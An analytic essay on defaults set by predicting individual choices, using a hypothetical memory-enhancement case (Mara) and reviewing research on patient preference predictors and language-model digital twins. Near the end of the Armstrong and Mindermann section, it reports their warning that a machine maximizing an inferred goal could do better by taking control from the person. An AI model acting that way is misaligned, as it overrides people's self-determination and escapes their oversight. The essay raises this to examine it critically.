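# Defaults set by predicting what each person would choose, and the case of human enhancement

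## What a default is, and the proposal to fit it to each person

A default is the outcome a person gets if they do nothing. For example, an employee who never returns the pension form is either enrolled in the plan or left out of it, depending on which default the employer has set. A choice architect is whoever designs the setting in which people choose, including the default. To opt out is to reject the default and take another option. When opting out is easy, a default doesn't force anyone to accept it, but more people usually end up with an option once it becomes the default. Researchers call this the default effect.

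Most defaults are impersonal, meaning everyone in a large group gets the same one. A personalized default varies with what the architect knows about each person. In one type, the predicted-choice default, the architect uses a person's own data and behavior to estimate which option that person would choose, then makes it the option they get by doing nothing. The idea of fitting defaults to individuals owes much to Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the economist Richard Thaler and later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

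### Why people stay with the default

Austrian law presumes that people consent to organ donation unless they object, while Germans have to sign up. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, put the consent rates at 99.9 percent in Austria and about 12 percent in Germany. The Austrian figure counts everyone who has never objected as consenting, including people who have never thought about it. Car insurance makes a better comparison because drivers had their own money at stake. In New Jersey, the default policy was cheap and left out the right to sue, and only about 20 percent of drivers paid extra for that right. In Pennsylvania, the default policy cost more and included the right to sue, and 75 percent of drivers kept it.

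Inertia accounts for part of this. To leave a default, a person has to think about the question, perhaps read something technical, and then decide, all of which they can put off. Even a tiny effort can be an obstacle. Sunstein cites a study of television audiences in which a 10 percent rise in one program's popularity raised the next program's on the same channel by two to three percent, although viewers could switch by pressing a button.

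People also read a default as a recommendation. They assume somebody sensible chose it, and they accept it if they know little about the options themselves. If this explanation is right, people who distrust whoever set the default should opt out more often, so researchers can use opt-out rates to distinguish it from inertia.

The remaining cause is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes a gain of the same size. People measure gains and losses from the default, so it determines what feels like a loss. Sunstein tested this on two randomly chosen groups of about 75 law students, who all imagined taking a job at a big-city law firm for $120,000 a year. The first group learned that state law guaranteed two weeks of vacation, and named the most salary they would give up for two more. The second group learned that the law gave them four weeks unless they agreed to waive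 two, and named the least they would accept from the firm to do so. The median answer was $6,000 in the first group and $13,000 in the second. About four first-year students refused to name any price, and Sunstein excluded their answers, so the real gap is somewhat wider.

Everyone in the survey had to write down a figure, so inertia cannot explain the difference. Loss aversion can, although the second group may also have inferred from the legal entitlement that four weeks is a normal amount of vacation. The salaries were imaginary and the groups were small. Even so, the result shows a difficulty in inferring what a person wants, since students who started out with the two weeks valued them twice as much as those who did not, and neither price is obviously the true one.

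Defaults have less effect when people already know what they want. In American states, both spouses keep their names by default, yet about 80 percent of women who marry change theirs. When a British savings plan set its default contribution at 12 percent of pay before tax, only about a quarter of employees were still at that rate a year later, and some 60 percent had moved to a lower one. Sunstein takes such cases as evidence that the ability to opt out is a safeguard against bad defaults. But the British employees who stayed at the high rate tended to have lower incomes. Sunstein suggests that they had more pressing worries or less confidence in their own judgment. If so, the safeguard was weakest for the employees who could least afford the high rate.

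### Impersonal defaults, active choice and personalized defaults

An architect can also do without a default by using active choice, which asks the person to choose and settles nothing until they answer. For example, a web browser may not open a page until its new owner has picked a privacy setting. Sunstein's 2012 draft compares active choice with impersonal and personalized defaults, and counts as best the arrangement with the lowest sum of decision costs (the time and trouble of choosing) and error costs (the harm of ending up with the wrong option). Sunstein (2017), in *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, added that one has to find out whether people experience choosing as a burden or a pleasure.

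An impersonal default takes almost no time for anyone, but it gives the wrong option to people who differ from the majority and do not get round to opting out. To limit these errors, Sunstein would have the architect select what most people would choose if they were adequately informed, while allowing for how strongly people feel. If 55 percent slightly prefer one option and 45 percent strongly prefer the other, the minority's option is probably the better default.

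Active choice overcomes inertia and protects people from an architect who is ignorant or self-interested. It also lets people with different needs get different outcomes. But it takes attention, and few people buying a phone would want to choose every feature before leaving the shop. On technical questions, it may lead to more mistakes than a competent architect would make.

Sunstein draws four propositions from this. An impersonal default is generally better than active choice when the question is confusing and unfamiliar, people would rather not choose, and they do not differ in ways that matter. Active choice is generally better when the architect lacks information, the question is familiar, people like to choose, and their situations vary. Where people vary, personalized defaults should generally replace impersonal ones. An accurate personalized default has significant advantages even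 over active choice, as long as the architect is trustworthy and people can opt out.

The bold claim is that a good guess about what people would choose can be better than asking them. Active choice is attractive in a varied population because different people get different things, and an accurate personalized default achieves the same fit without taking up anyone's time. The 2012 draft therefore says that such defaults have "almost all of the advantages of active choosing without the disadvantages." In the abstract of the published article, *Deciding by Default*, "almost all" became "most (not all)."

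One of the missing advantages is learning. In a footnote to the draft, Sunstein concedes that personalized defaults do not promote it and that active choice is preferable on that count. Someone whose employer puts them in the right pension plan without asking learns nothing about pensions. Sunstein treats this as a qualification. How much it matters depends on what else people gain from deciding, which a sum of decision and error costs may not capture.

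The argument also depends a good deal on its conditions. An architect who can predict what someone wants can usually also predict what they will fail to notice. Sunstein describes companies that give customers a free hotel room and in the same step enroll them in a program costing $15 a month, which many will not notice for a long time. Easy exit alone does not solve this problem, because companies with an interest in the outcome can also push people to leave a default that protects them. In 2010 the Federal Reserve barred American banks from charging overdraft fees unless the customer had signed up for overdraft coverage. The banks made signing up as simple as pressing a button on a cash machine, and one of them described the choice as keeping the account "working the same." Large numbers of customers left the protective default.

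Accuracy also has a drawback, since the architect must gather a great deal of information about each person, which raises privacy worries. *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, The Regulatory Review's report of a talk Sunstein gave at the University of Pennsylvania, records his answer, which is to have people actively choose their privacy settings, with no default.

### From age groups to a single person

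Defaults can be personalized to different degrees. Most coarsely, an employer can sort staff by age or income and give a sixty-year-old a different default retirement portfolio from a thirty-year-old. American universities already did this when Sunstein wrote, and he cites research suggesting that defaults that vary with age can raise the probability of enrollment in the default plan by 60 percent. A firm can be more precise by extrapolating from the choices of similar people, as Amazon does when it recommends one mystery writer to readers of another. Sunstein notes that such a recommendation is not a default, because a customer who does nothing buys nothing. The most precise defaults are based on a long record of one person's own choices, much as spouses order for each other in restaurants. A travel site that knows where a customer likes to sit can assign that seat unless told otherwise.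 Sunstein imagines a choice architect doing the same for one "Joe Smith" with health insurance, privacy and much else, and revising the settings daily or even hourly.

The idea has spread to contracts and wills. *Personalizing default rules and disclosure with Big Data*, by Porat and Lior Strahilevitz, describes a legal system in which the terms that apply when someone has specified nothing would depend on that person's personality, characteristics and past behavior.

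Ordinary people may be less keen. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) defends leaving some decisions to others, but he reports that most of the people he surveyed rejected predictive shopping, in which a seller uses data about past choices to pick purchases for them.

Artificial intelligence has made finely personalized defaults more feasible. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, a draft of an article published in 2025, discusses "choice engines," systems that use information about a person to recommend or preselect an option. A shopper might by default see a simple or a detailed version of such an engine, depending on which the AI predicts they would pick if informed and free of behavioral biases. For pensions, the draft instead proposes enrolling each employee in the plan most likely to improve their well-being, which Sunstein says is not necessarily what their own choices would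 reveal. Both proposals personalize the default, but only the one for shoppers relies on a predicted choice, and that choice is an idealized shopper's. Sunstein also warns that an engine may be too crude to identify individual tastes, may have biases of its own, or may be designed by people serving their own interests.

His 2026 writing takes the same position. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that choice engines can respect freedom of choice, "not least through personalization," and calls for legal safeguards against deceptive and manipulative ones. Personalization also helps manipulators. *Algorithmic Harm* (Sunstein and Bar-Gill, 2026), a reply to critics, attributes to personalization both the benefits that algorithms bring consumers and the harm they do to consumers who are badly informed or biased. *Ethical Nudging* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that some nudges promote autonomy by freeing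 people's limited attention for the things they care about most. In a November post, *Nudging and Its Discontents*, Sunstein (2026) still defines nudges as interventions that preserve freedom of choice, and expects AI to make governments much better at nudging, "frequently for better" and sometimes for worse.

Sunstein (2026), however, concedes in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* that the case for leaving people alone is strong when they differ from one another, are well informed and are free of bias. A default for such people would have to be justified by the time it saves them, since they have no errors for it to correct.

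### The case of Mara

Defaults for pension plans and airline seats have modest stakes, and a person who dislikes one can usually change it later. Human enhancement is a harder test of the proposal. An enhancement is a change to body or mind meant to raise a person's abilities above their healthy level. For example, a drug that gives a healthy person a better memory than they ever had is an enhancement, whereas one that restores a failing memory is a treatment. A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, presumably including predicting what people will choose.

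Mara, a competent adult, has not answered an offer of a permanent memory enhancement. She may be putting off the decision, or she may be quietly unwilling. A superintelligent system predicts, with probability 0.95, that she would accept.

Under active choice, the provider would ask Mara again and do nothing until she replied. In the meantime she would keep the memory she has, so for her an unanswered question has the same effect as a default of no enhancement. Active choice is therefore less neutral than it sounds. Under a predicted-choice default, the provider would set a date, tell her about it, and enhance her on that date unless she objected. If the provider is honest and a single word from her would stop the procedure, Sunstein's conditions appear to hold until the procedure takes place. After that she can't opt out, because the change is permanent.

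In *Autonomy by Default*, Sunstein denies that defaults as such intrude on anyone's autonomy, and he regards automatic voter registration as better than making people sign up. But he makes an exception for certain losses, which may happen only after "an explicit expression of a person's will." His main example is the loss of body parts. If presumed consent to organ donation is wrong, he argues, it is because people should not lose parts of their bodies without having said yes. This exception is a reason to hesitate in Mara's case, though her case only partly resembles organ donation. The procedure alters her brain, which is similar to taking an organ, but it is meant to benefit only her, as enrolling her in a pension would. Sunstein leaves open which contexts require an explicit yes.

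Suppose the system correctly predicts that Mara would accept if she answered. Enhancing her unless she objects would then give her what she would have chosen, but the provider would have acted without her answer. Would the provider be respecting her or deciding for her?

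## What exactly is being predicted

The system in Mara's case gives a probability of 0.95 that she would accept. To check that figure or act on it, people need to know the target of prediction, which is the thing the system is trying to predict. "What she would choose" has at least four possible targets. It could mean the answer Mara would give if asked today, or the considered answer she would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. It could also mean the option that best fits her deeper values, whatever she would say about it, or how she would later judge the outcome.

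### How the four targets come apart

Suppose Mara is a translator who has spent her adult life learning languages, and once moved to a dangerous region to learn one. Two of her colleagues have had the enhancement, and she is tired of falling behind them. If the provider asked her today, she would say yes. If she had a month and all the facts, she would learn that the surgeon operates on patients while they are awake, and her old dread of operations would grow until she refused. But accepting would fit her values better, because she has taken greater risks for her languages before and is ashamed of the dread. Some years after the operation, however, she might find that she cannot stop reliving a quarrel with her late sister, and wish she had declined.

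A system could predict all of this correctly and still give the provider two yeses and two noes. For example, it could without contradiction put the probability that someone would say yes today at 0.95 and the probability that they would say yes after careful thought at 0.3, because these are different events.

The later verdict also depends on which later self gives it, since Mara might have been just as content if she had kept her old memory. Medicine has a similar problem. The 2026 article *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes a patient's present preferences about a future illness from those of the person who will one day have it. It cites a review of end-of-life care research in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30 percent changed unpredictably. A system that learned only from what people say beforehand could miss those changes.

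Designers run into the problem as soon as they try to build something. Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Up close and personal*, describes planning an AI tool with clinicians and computer scientists in Zurich. It would help doctors decide whether to resuscitate patients who could not speak for themselves. The decision looked simple, since the answer is yes or no, but the team found five things the tool might predict:

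- the resuscitation instruction the patient had
- the instruction the patient would have wanted
- the instruction that doctor and patient would probably have agreed on together
- whether staff would in fact attempt resuscitation
- the instruction that would probably be best for the patient

The team designed a model that needed data on patients' preferences about specific outcomes, which hospitals had only begun to collect. A designer without such data might instead train a system on past instructions or past resuscitations. That system could predict what hospitals do very accurately but predict what patients want poorly.

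Bioethicists met the same ambiguity before anyone proposed using AI. When patients cannot decide, doctors in many countries ask a relative for a substituted judgment, a decision based on what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, another 2026 article, splits this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this is the right thing to do. But Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the usual wording leaves even the factual question without a definite answer, because it does not specify how competent to imagine the patient or what else to assume about the patient's outlook and circumstances. A patient imagined as rested and calm may decide differently from the same patient imagined in pain. Mara is already competent, but her answer may also depend on whether we imagine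 her before or after lunch with her enhanced colleagues.

### Choice or values

Researchers now debate which of these targets to use for preference predictors, systems that estimate what a particular person would choose. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one for medicine that would infer an incapacitated patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics. A later proposal, the personalized patient preference predictor, would further train a language model on the patient's own writings and records. In 2024 Schwan asked whether it should predict the choice the patient would make or the option most consistent with the patient's values and fundamental commitments. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who are developing the idea, agree with Schwan that it should predict the option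 most consistent with the patient's values.

They give the example of a patient with a morbid fear of needles, who would have refused intravenous medication while still able to decide. They think doctors should not rule out the medication for that reason. They take the same view of choices that come from weakness of will or a passing emotional state. In most cases, though, they expect the option that fits a patient's values to be the one the patient would choose.

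The example is persuasive partly because the patient is unconscious, so they will not feel the terror that led to the refusal and nobody can ask them about it. Mara would feel her dread right up to the operation, and the provider can ask her anything.

Values are hard to measure, though they may seem a firmer basis for prediction than choices. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research*, a 2022 review, describes personal values as fairly consistent, stable and affirmed as one's own, whereas preferences are more fluid and take shape as people gain information. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey published in 2017, 810 patients aged 50 and over rated the importance of eight values from 1 to 10. Of the 24 correlations the researchers had predicted among the ratings, only 14 were statistically significant, nearly all of those were negligible in size, and some went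 in the opposite direction. For example, the researchers expected patients who cared more about being comfortable to care less about living as long as possible, but the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.08. This doesn't show that the patients had no values, because someone can sincerely give both comfort and long life a 9 on a scale that doesn't require choosing between them. But a system that has only the ratings can't predict which of the two that patient would give up.

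The larger problem with aiming at values is that the system now corrects the person, and no choice the person makes can show that the correction is wrong. A forecast of today's answers is easy to check. If the system gives each of a hundred people a 0.95 probability of accepting, about 95 should say yes when asked. Considered answers are harder to check, because researchers have to give people the facts and time to think about them, but it can be done. Later verdicts can eventually be checked too, but only for the lives people actually led. If the system classifies enhancement as fitting Mara's values and she refuses, it can classify her refusal as a result of dread. It can do the same with her reply if she denies that dread is the reason.

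The tests that Earp and colleagues propose do not solve this problem. Following earlier research, they would describe hypothetical illnesses to competent people, ask what treatment they would want, and compare the replies with the predictions. This is a sensible way to test predictions of choices. But a system meant to predict what fits a person's values would be marked wrong whenever it correctly discounted a participant's fear of needles and the participant honestly refused treatment. Researchers could exclude such replies, but they would first have to decide which ones expressed fear rather than conviction, which is the judgment the system is supposed to make.

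People's reasons also matter more when a system aims at their values rather than their choices. Some critics doubt that a language model can understand a patient's reasoning. Earp and colleagues answer that it is useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. This is right if the system is predicting his choice. But one patient may refuse a drip out of terror, and another because they have thought about it and want to die at home. A system aimed at values should set aside the first refusal but not the second, and only the patients' reasons distinguish the two.

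As a partial remedy, Earp and colleagues suggest that the system could cite its evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, whom a stroke had left unable to communicate. Relatives and doctors could then judge how much weight to give the email. Mara could do this for herself. If the provider showed her the evidence and she agreed that she wanted to be rid of the dread, the correction would be partly her own. But the provider would then be talking with her and could simply ask whether she wanted the operation.

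### Why behavior alone cannot identify a mistake

A system cannot tell Mara's mistakes from her wishes by her behavior alone, however much of it the system observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that this is true in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a machine watches what someone does and infers what they want.

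Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in three parts. The policy, written π, lists what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, turns those wants into actions, and it includes the person's good sense, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function fit the behavior if the planner, given the reward function, produces the policy: *p*(*R*) = π. They then assume an observer who knows π perfectly. This observer can already predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing by watching longer, but still has to work out *R*.

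At least three explanations always fit:

- **A rational agent with goal *R*.** Give a score of 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A planner that always picks the highest score then reproduces the person's behavior exactly.
- **An anti-rational agent with goal −*R*.** Reverse every score, and let the planner always pick the lowest. The two reversals cancel out, and the behavior is the same.
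- **An agent with no goal.** Score everything 0, and let the planner ignore the scores and simply follow π.

If we reverse both Mara's wants and the way she acts on them in even the most sensible account of her wants and biases, the new account fits her behavior equally well. Any goal can fit her behavior if it is paired with the right planner.

Suppose the system is certain that Mara would, if asked, accept an operation to improve her memory. She might accept because she wants a better memory. She might instead want above all to keep the memory she has, but always choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she might have no preference and just be disposed to say yes. The prediction is the same in all three cases, but the operation would give her what she wants in the first, give her what she most wants to avoid in the second, and neither satisfy nor frustrate any wish in the third.

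Nobody would take the second Mara seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that such explanations can't be ruled out as needlessly complicated. They measured an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. Each of the three artificial ones can be built from the behavior in a few short steps, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a realistic account adds little more than two minus signs.

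The realistic account is probably longer than the artificial ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A rule of choosing the simplest explanation would therefore tend to favor an empty one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but do not prove it. Their proofs about the artificial explanations assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is very short.

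So a system can forecast behavior without a theory of error, but it needs one to remove someone's mistakes. To separate wants from mistakes, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, so the result is no reason to give up on understanding anyone. If a system assumes that a fear Mara is ashamed of is not part of what she wants, her diary becomes good evidence about her values. But forecasting her behavior accurately cannot show that the assumption is correct, because two systems with different assumptions could both predict her perfectly and recommend opposite things for her. Superintelligence would not remove this problem, which remains even with perfect prediction.

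Looking inside the person might help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident play that he will beat her. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see which calculation she made. A scan of Mara's brain might offer similar clues, but someone would still have to work out what her brain states stood for.

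Of the four targets, only the fit with Mara's values requires separating her wants from her errors in this way. Her answer today, her considered answer and her later verdict are things she would say in some situation, so a good enough forecaster could predict them directly once someone specified the situation. But a complete forecast of Mara's behavior also covers what she would say after a month with a skilled manipulator, and whoever defines her considered answer has to explain why that month does not count as reflection.

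Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine that inferred Mara's goal and tried to maximize it could do better by taking control from her, since people pursue their goals imperfectly. They note that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination, so it includes no reason for the machine to leave her in control.

### Whether there are true preferences to find

A theory of error also assumes that the person has a correct preference from which the error departs. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, the philosopher Hausman (2022) doubts that this is always so. Hausman is responding to Thaler and Sunstein's aim of making people better off "as judged by themselves." If people's choices are mistaken by their own standards, they must have better preferences behind those choices, and economists speak of "purifying" the choices to find them.

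In some cases this makes sense. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and did not want to die, so correcting her false belief is enough to show that she made a mistake. Hausman contrasts her with Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday and regrets it on Wednesday. Mary knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her, and either day's preference could be her true one. The sight of the dessert may have distorted Tuesday's preference, or she may be a lover of food whose regret on Wednesday comes from a strict upbringing.

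Hausman's main argument comes from behavioral economics, which has found that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. In that case, an economist who purifies someone's preferences is making up a ranking that the person never had. In *Individual Agency in Behavioral Public Policy*, the economist Malte Dold likewise concludes that the way preferences form casts doubt on whether analysts can detect true ones.

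As a replacement, Hausman proposes rules of thumb about what is good for most people. A cafeteria can put the fruit in front because fruit is healthier than mousse and anyone who wants mousse can still take it. This is a reasonable defense of many ordinary defaults, but it gives little support to personalized ones, since a rule about most people is a reason to give everyone the same default. Such rules would not help Mara's provider much either, because people have long experience of overeating and saving too little but none of permanent memory enhancement.

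In *What I Really, Really Want*, Engelen and Ivanković defend true preferences, which they describe as more fundamental and stable than passing impulses and more important to the people who have them. They mention several ways of identifying true preferences, including Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Mary has one if she wishes she did not want the mousse. They argue that without some such idea, it is hard to make sense of the familiar experience of failing to live the life one wants.

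Some object that outsiders cannot know anyone's true preferences. Engelen and Ivanković reply that surveys and statistics can show where people predictably go wrong, and that anyone whom a nudge steers wrongly remains free to resist it. Mara can resist only until the operation. Stability is not a sure guide to her true preferences, because a phobia can last a lifetime. Her shame about her dread is better evidence, since it suggests that she does not regard the dread as part of who she is.

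The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hausman accepts that a long-time vegetarian is unlikely to order a steak on a whim, and Engelen and Ivanković do not claim that every choice has a true preference behind it. They are right that some commitments are more a person's own than others. But a person's deep commitments can fail to settle a particular question, especially an unfamiliar one. Mara loves languages and may also be attached to the mind she has always had, but she may never have had to weigh one against the other. The philosopher Sarah Raskoff calls such preferences incomplete, and holds that people settle them by deciding how to weigh their values or what kind of person to be.

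If Mara's preferences are incomplete in this way, a system can't identify the option that best fits her values, because no option definitely does. It could still correctly predict how she would make up her mind if someone asked her today. But her answer may depend on how the question is worded. She might say yes if the provider asked whether she would like to remember every language she learns, and no if it asked whether she would like a surgeon to alter her brain.

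## From personal records to a prediction, and how accurate it is

Suppose Mara's provider chooses to predict the answer she would give if someone asked her today, since that is the easiest target to check. A system still has to turn some set of records into a probability. The methods for doing this differ in what they need from the person and in how different the new question is from anything the records cover.

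### Past choices and similar people

The simplest method counts a person's earlier choices of the same kind and predicts the most common one. A shopping site can use it to fill in a customer's card and delivery speed, and Sunstein points out that the information costs the site almost nothing because customers supply it as they shop. The prediction goes wrong when people change or want variety. Someone who ordered fish last week may want something else tonight. The method also doesn't work when the choice is new, and Sunstein's example is the privacy settings on a newly bought computer.

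A system can fill that gap by extrapolating from another domain. Sunstein suggests that someone's privacy choices in health insurance may indicate what they would want elsewhere. The system needs the person's choices in the first domain and a measure of how closely choices in the two domains are correlated, which it can learn only from people who have made choices in both. It then estimates the probability that the person would choose a given option. When the prediction is wrong, it is usually because a correlation that holds for most people does not hold for this person. For example, a man who hides his medical records from his employer may be happy to publish his holiday photographs.

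A prediction can also use the choices of similar people instead of the person's own. Medicine has the most developed version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal, by Rid and Wendler, to 2014. They proposed surveying a large number of people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experience of illness, and asking them which treatments they would want in a range of imagined medical situations. A statistical model would estimate how strongly each characteristic correlates with each answer. Staff could then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and get the probability that such a person would want the treatment.

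*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which this can fail. S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might correctly show that most young women of her background would not want it, but S might be an exception.

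Relatives now make such predictions, and they are often wrong. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, predicted the patient's wishes correctly about 68 percent of the time. Earp and colleagues cite this review among others and describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance, which is a little harsh if chance means a coin toss.

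Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to try to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data that hospitals keep in electronic records, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. They trained each model on four fifths of the participants, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three models predicted participants' choices better than their own partners did.

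An accuracy of 70.6 percent is more impressive the more evenly opinion divides. If, say, 65 percent of participants had wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would have scored 65 percent without using any information about individuals. The comparison with partners is more informative, because partners and models predicted the same people's answers. For an unconscious patient, a small improvement on a partner's guess is worth having. Mara is awake, so the provider has to compare its prediction with her own reply.

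### Training a language model on someone's writing

The personalized patient preference predictor, which Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, could learn from emails, blog posts, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, purchases, and browsing history. Patients could also answer questionnaires while they were well, or play a phone game that made them trade one good against another. If the patient had left too little material, relatives could add what they knew.

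The prediction would come from fine-tuning a language model. A language model produces text by estimating which word or fragment is likely to come next, and it learns these probabilities from an enormous body of general writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small collection, here the patient's records, which shifts the probabilities toward what this patient would write. Designers can give a medical questionnaire more weight than a shopping history by training the model on it more times. Staff would then ask the model which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how involved the patient would want the family to be in the decision.

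When Earp and colleagues made the proposal, nobody had built such a system. They relied on analogies, such as a model fine-tuned on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which gave answers convincingly like Dennett's to questions the works did not address. But a philosopher's published views are an unusually good guide to what they will say next, whereas most people's emails contain little about resuscitation.

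Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, explains how fine-tuning could go wrong even when the relevant material exists. In the example, Alice has belonged for most of her life to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralyzed people is a sin, and she has repeated this view in many messages. Recently she has told a close friend that she doubts it, while still telling her family what they expect to hear. After a car crash she cannot speak. A model fine-tuned on all her messages will tend to reproduce her old view because it occurs most often. Fine-tuning also discards each message's date, its recipient, and whether she was joking. Extra training on important sources would not help much, since both views appear in private conversations with people close to her.

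If Alice's messages contained nothing relevant, the model would still answer, using patterns from its general training. It could phrase that answer in her style, so her family might mistake the average opinion for hers.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could use people's writing to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, or to the model's default guess about how people score. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. A model that predicts near-average scores for everyone can still have a low average error, because most people are near the average. To find out whether a model has learned anything about individuals, researchers have to check its predictions for people with unusually high or low scores.

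Critics of the personalized predictor also observe that politeness or word choice in a prompt can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that designers can combine the answers to many wordings, and that people's answers depend on wording too. Combining answers would make the prediction steadier, but if Mara's own answer depends on the wording, the provider may not be able to tell from the prediction.

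### Agents built from interviews

Researchers can also interview the person instead of searching old emails. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), a team from Stanford and Google DeepMind had 1,052 Americans interviewed. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, an AI interviewer spent two hours asking each participant about their life story and their views on controversial issues, and chose follow-up questions based on the answers. A language model read each transcript from the standpoint of an expert, such as a social psychologist or an economist, and assessed the participant's personality. The team then put the transcript in the memory of an agent, a program that uses a language model to answer new questions as that participant would.

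The team gave agents and participants the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, and asked the participants again two weeks later. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the agents matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own.

That 85 percent is a normalized accuracy, the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Suppose people repeat 80 percent of their answers after two weeks, and the model matches 68 percent of the original answers. Its normalized accuracy is 68 divided by 80, or 85 percent, even though it gets 32 of every hundred answers wrong.

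Dividing a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers is reasonable, because people answer some questions almost at random and a model can hardly match an answer that the person would not give again. But the division raises a model's score most where people are least consistent. If people repeated only 60 percent of their answers and a model matched 54 percent, its normalized accuracy would be 90 percent, although it would be wrong nearly half the time.

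Normalized accuracy can exceed 100 percent. If someone randomly answers yes to a question 90 percent of the time and no the other 10 percent, two of their answers agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that always predicts yes is right 90 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.9 / 0.82, or about 110 percent. A score of 100 percent therefore does not mean that the model has captured everything about the person.

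Both sides of the medical debate have misread the Stanford result. Earp and colleagues (2026) cite it as an accuracy of about 85 percent, which approaches people's own consistency, and Marchegiani writes that the agents were right 84 percent of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes clear that the figure is "not a raw agreement rate." This matters for defaults because people who get the wrong option are no better off for having answered a survey inconsistently.

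*Identity from the Outside* reports that agents with interviews scored about 15 points higher in normalized accuracy than agents with only demographic facts. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, cite newer figures from the same team that put the gap at nine points, with 83 percent for agents with interviews and 74 percent for those without. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the score to 86 percent. In economic games, where players decide such things as how far to trust someone with money, normalized accuracy was only 66 percent. Accepting an operation is more like making such a decision than giving an opinion in a survey, so the lower figure may be the better guide to Mara's case.

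### Digital twins that resemble everybody

Researchers often call a model of one person a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the Stanford data are not public, and that outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. A participant who spent part of the two-hour interview on politics may already have answered some of the test questions.

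A public alternative, Twin-2K-500, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its basic twins had a raw accuracy of 71.7 percent and a normalized accuracy of about 87.7 percent, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers with about 82 percent accuracy. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects that experiments had found in the same people.

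Even the raw accuracy figure needs careful reading, because it measures how close the twin's answers are to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 83 percent. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a program that answered 4 to every question would score about 71 percent.

Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, registered in advance, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. In all, 1,784 people took part. Each twin was based on one person's earlier answers. They compared the twins with models given only 14 demographic facts, models given no information about the person, and random answers. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers to each question, which shows whether people who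 gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| Information about the person | Raw accuracy (closeness) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| None, with random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The difference in accuracy between full twins and demographic models was too small to distinguish from chance, but the correlations show that the extra answers helped a little. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins also differed less from one another than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

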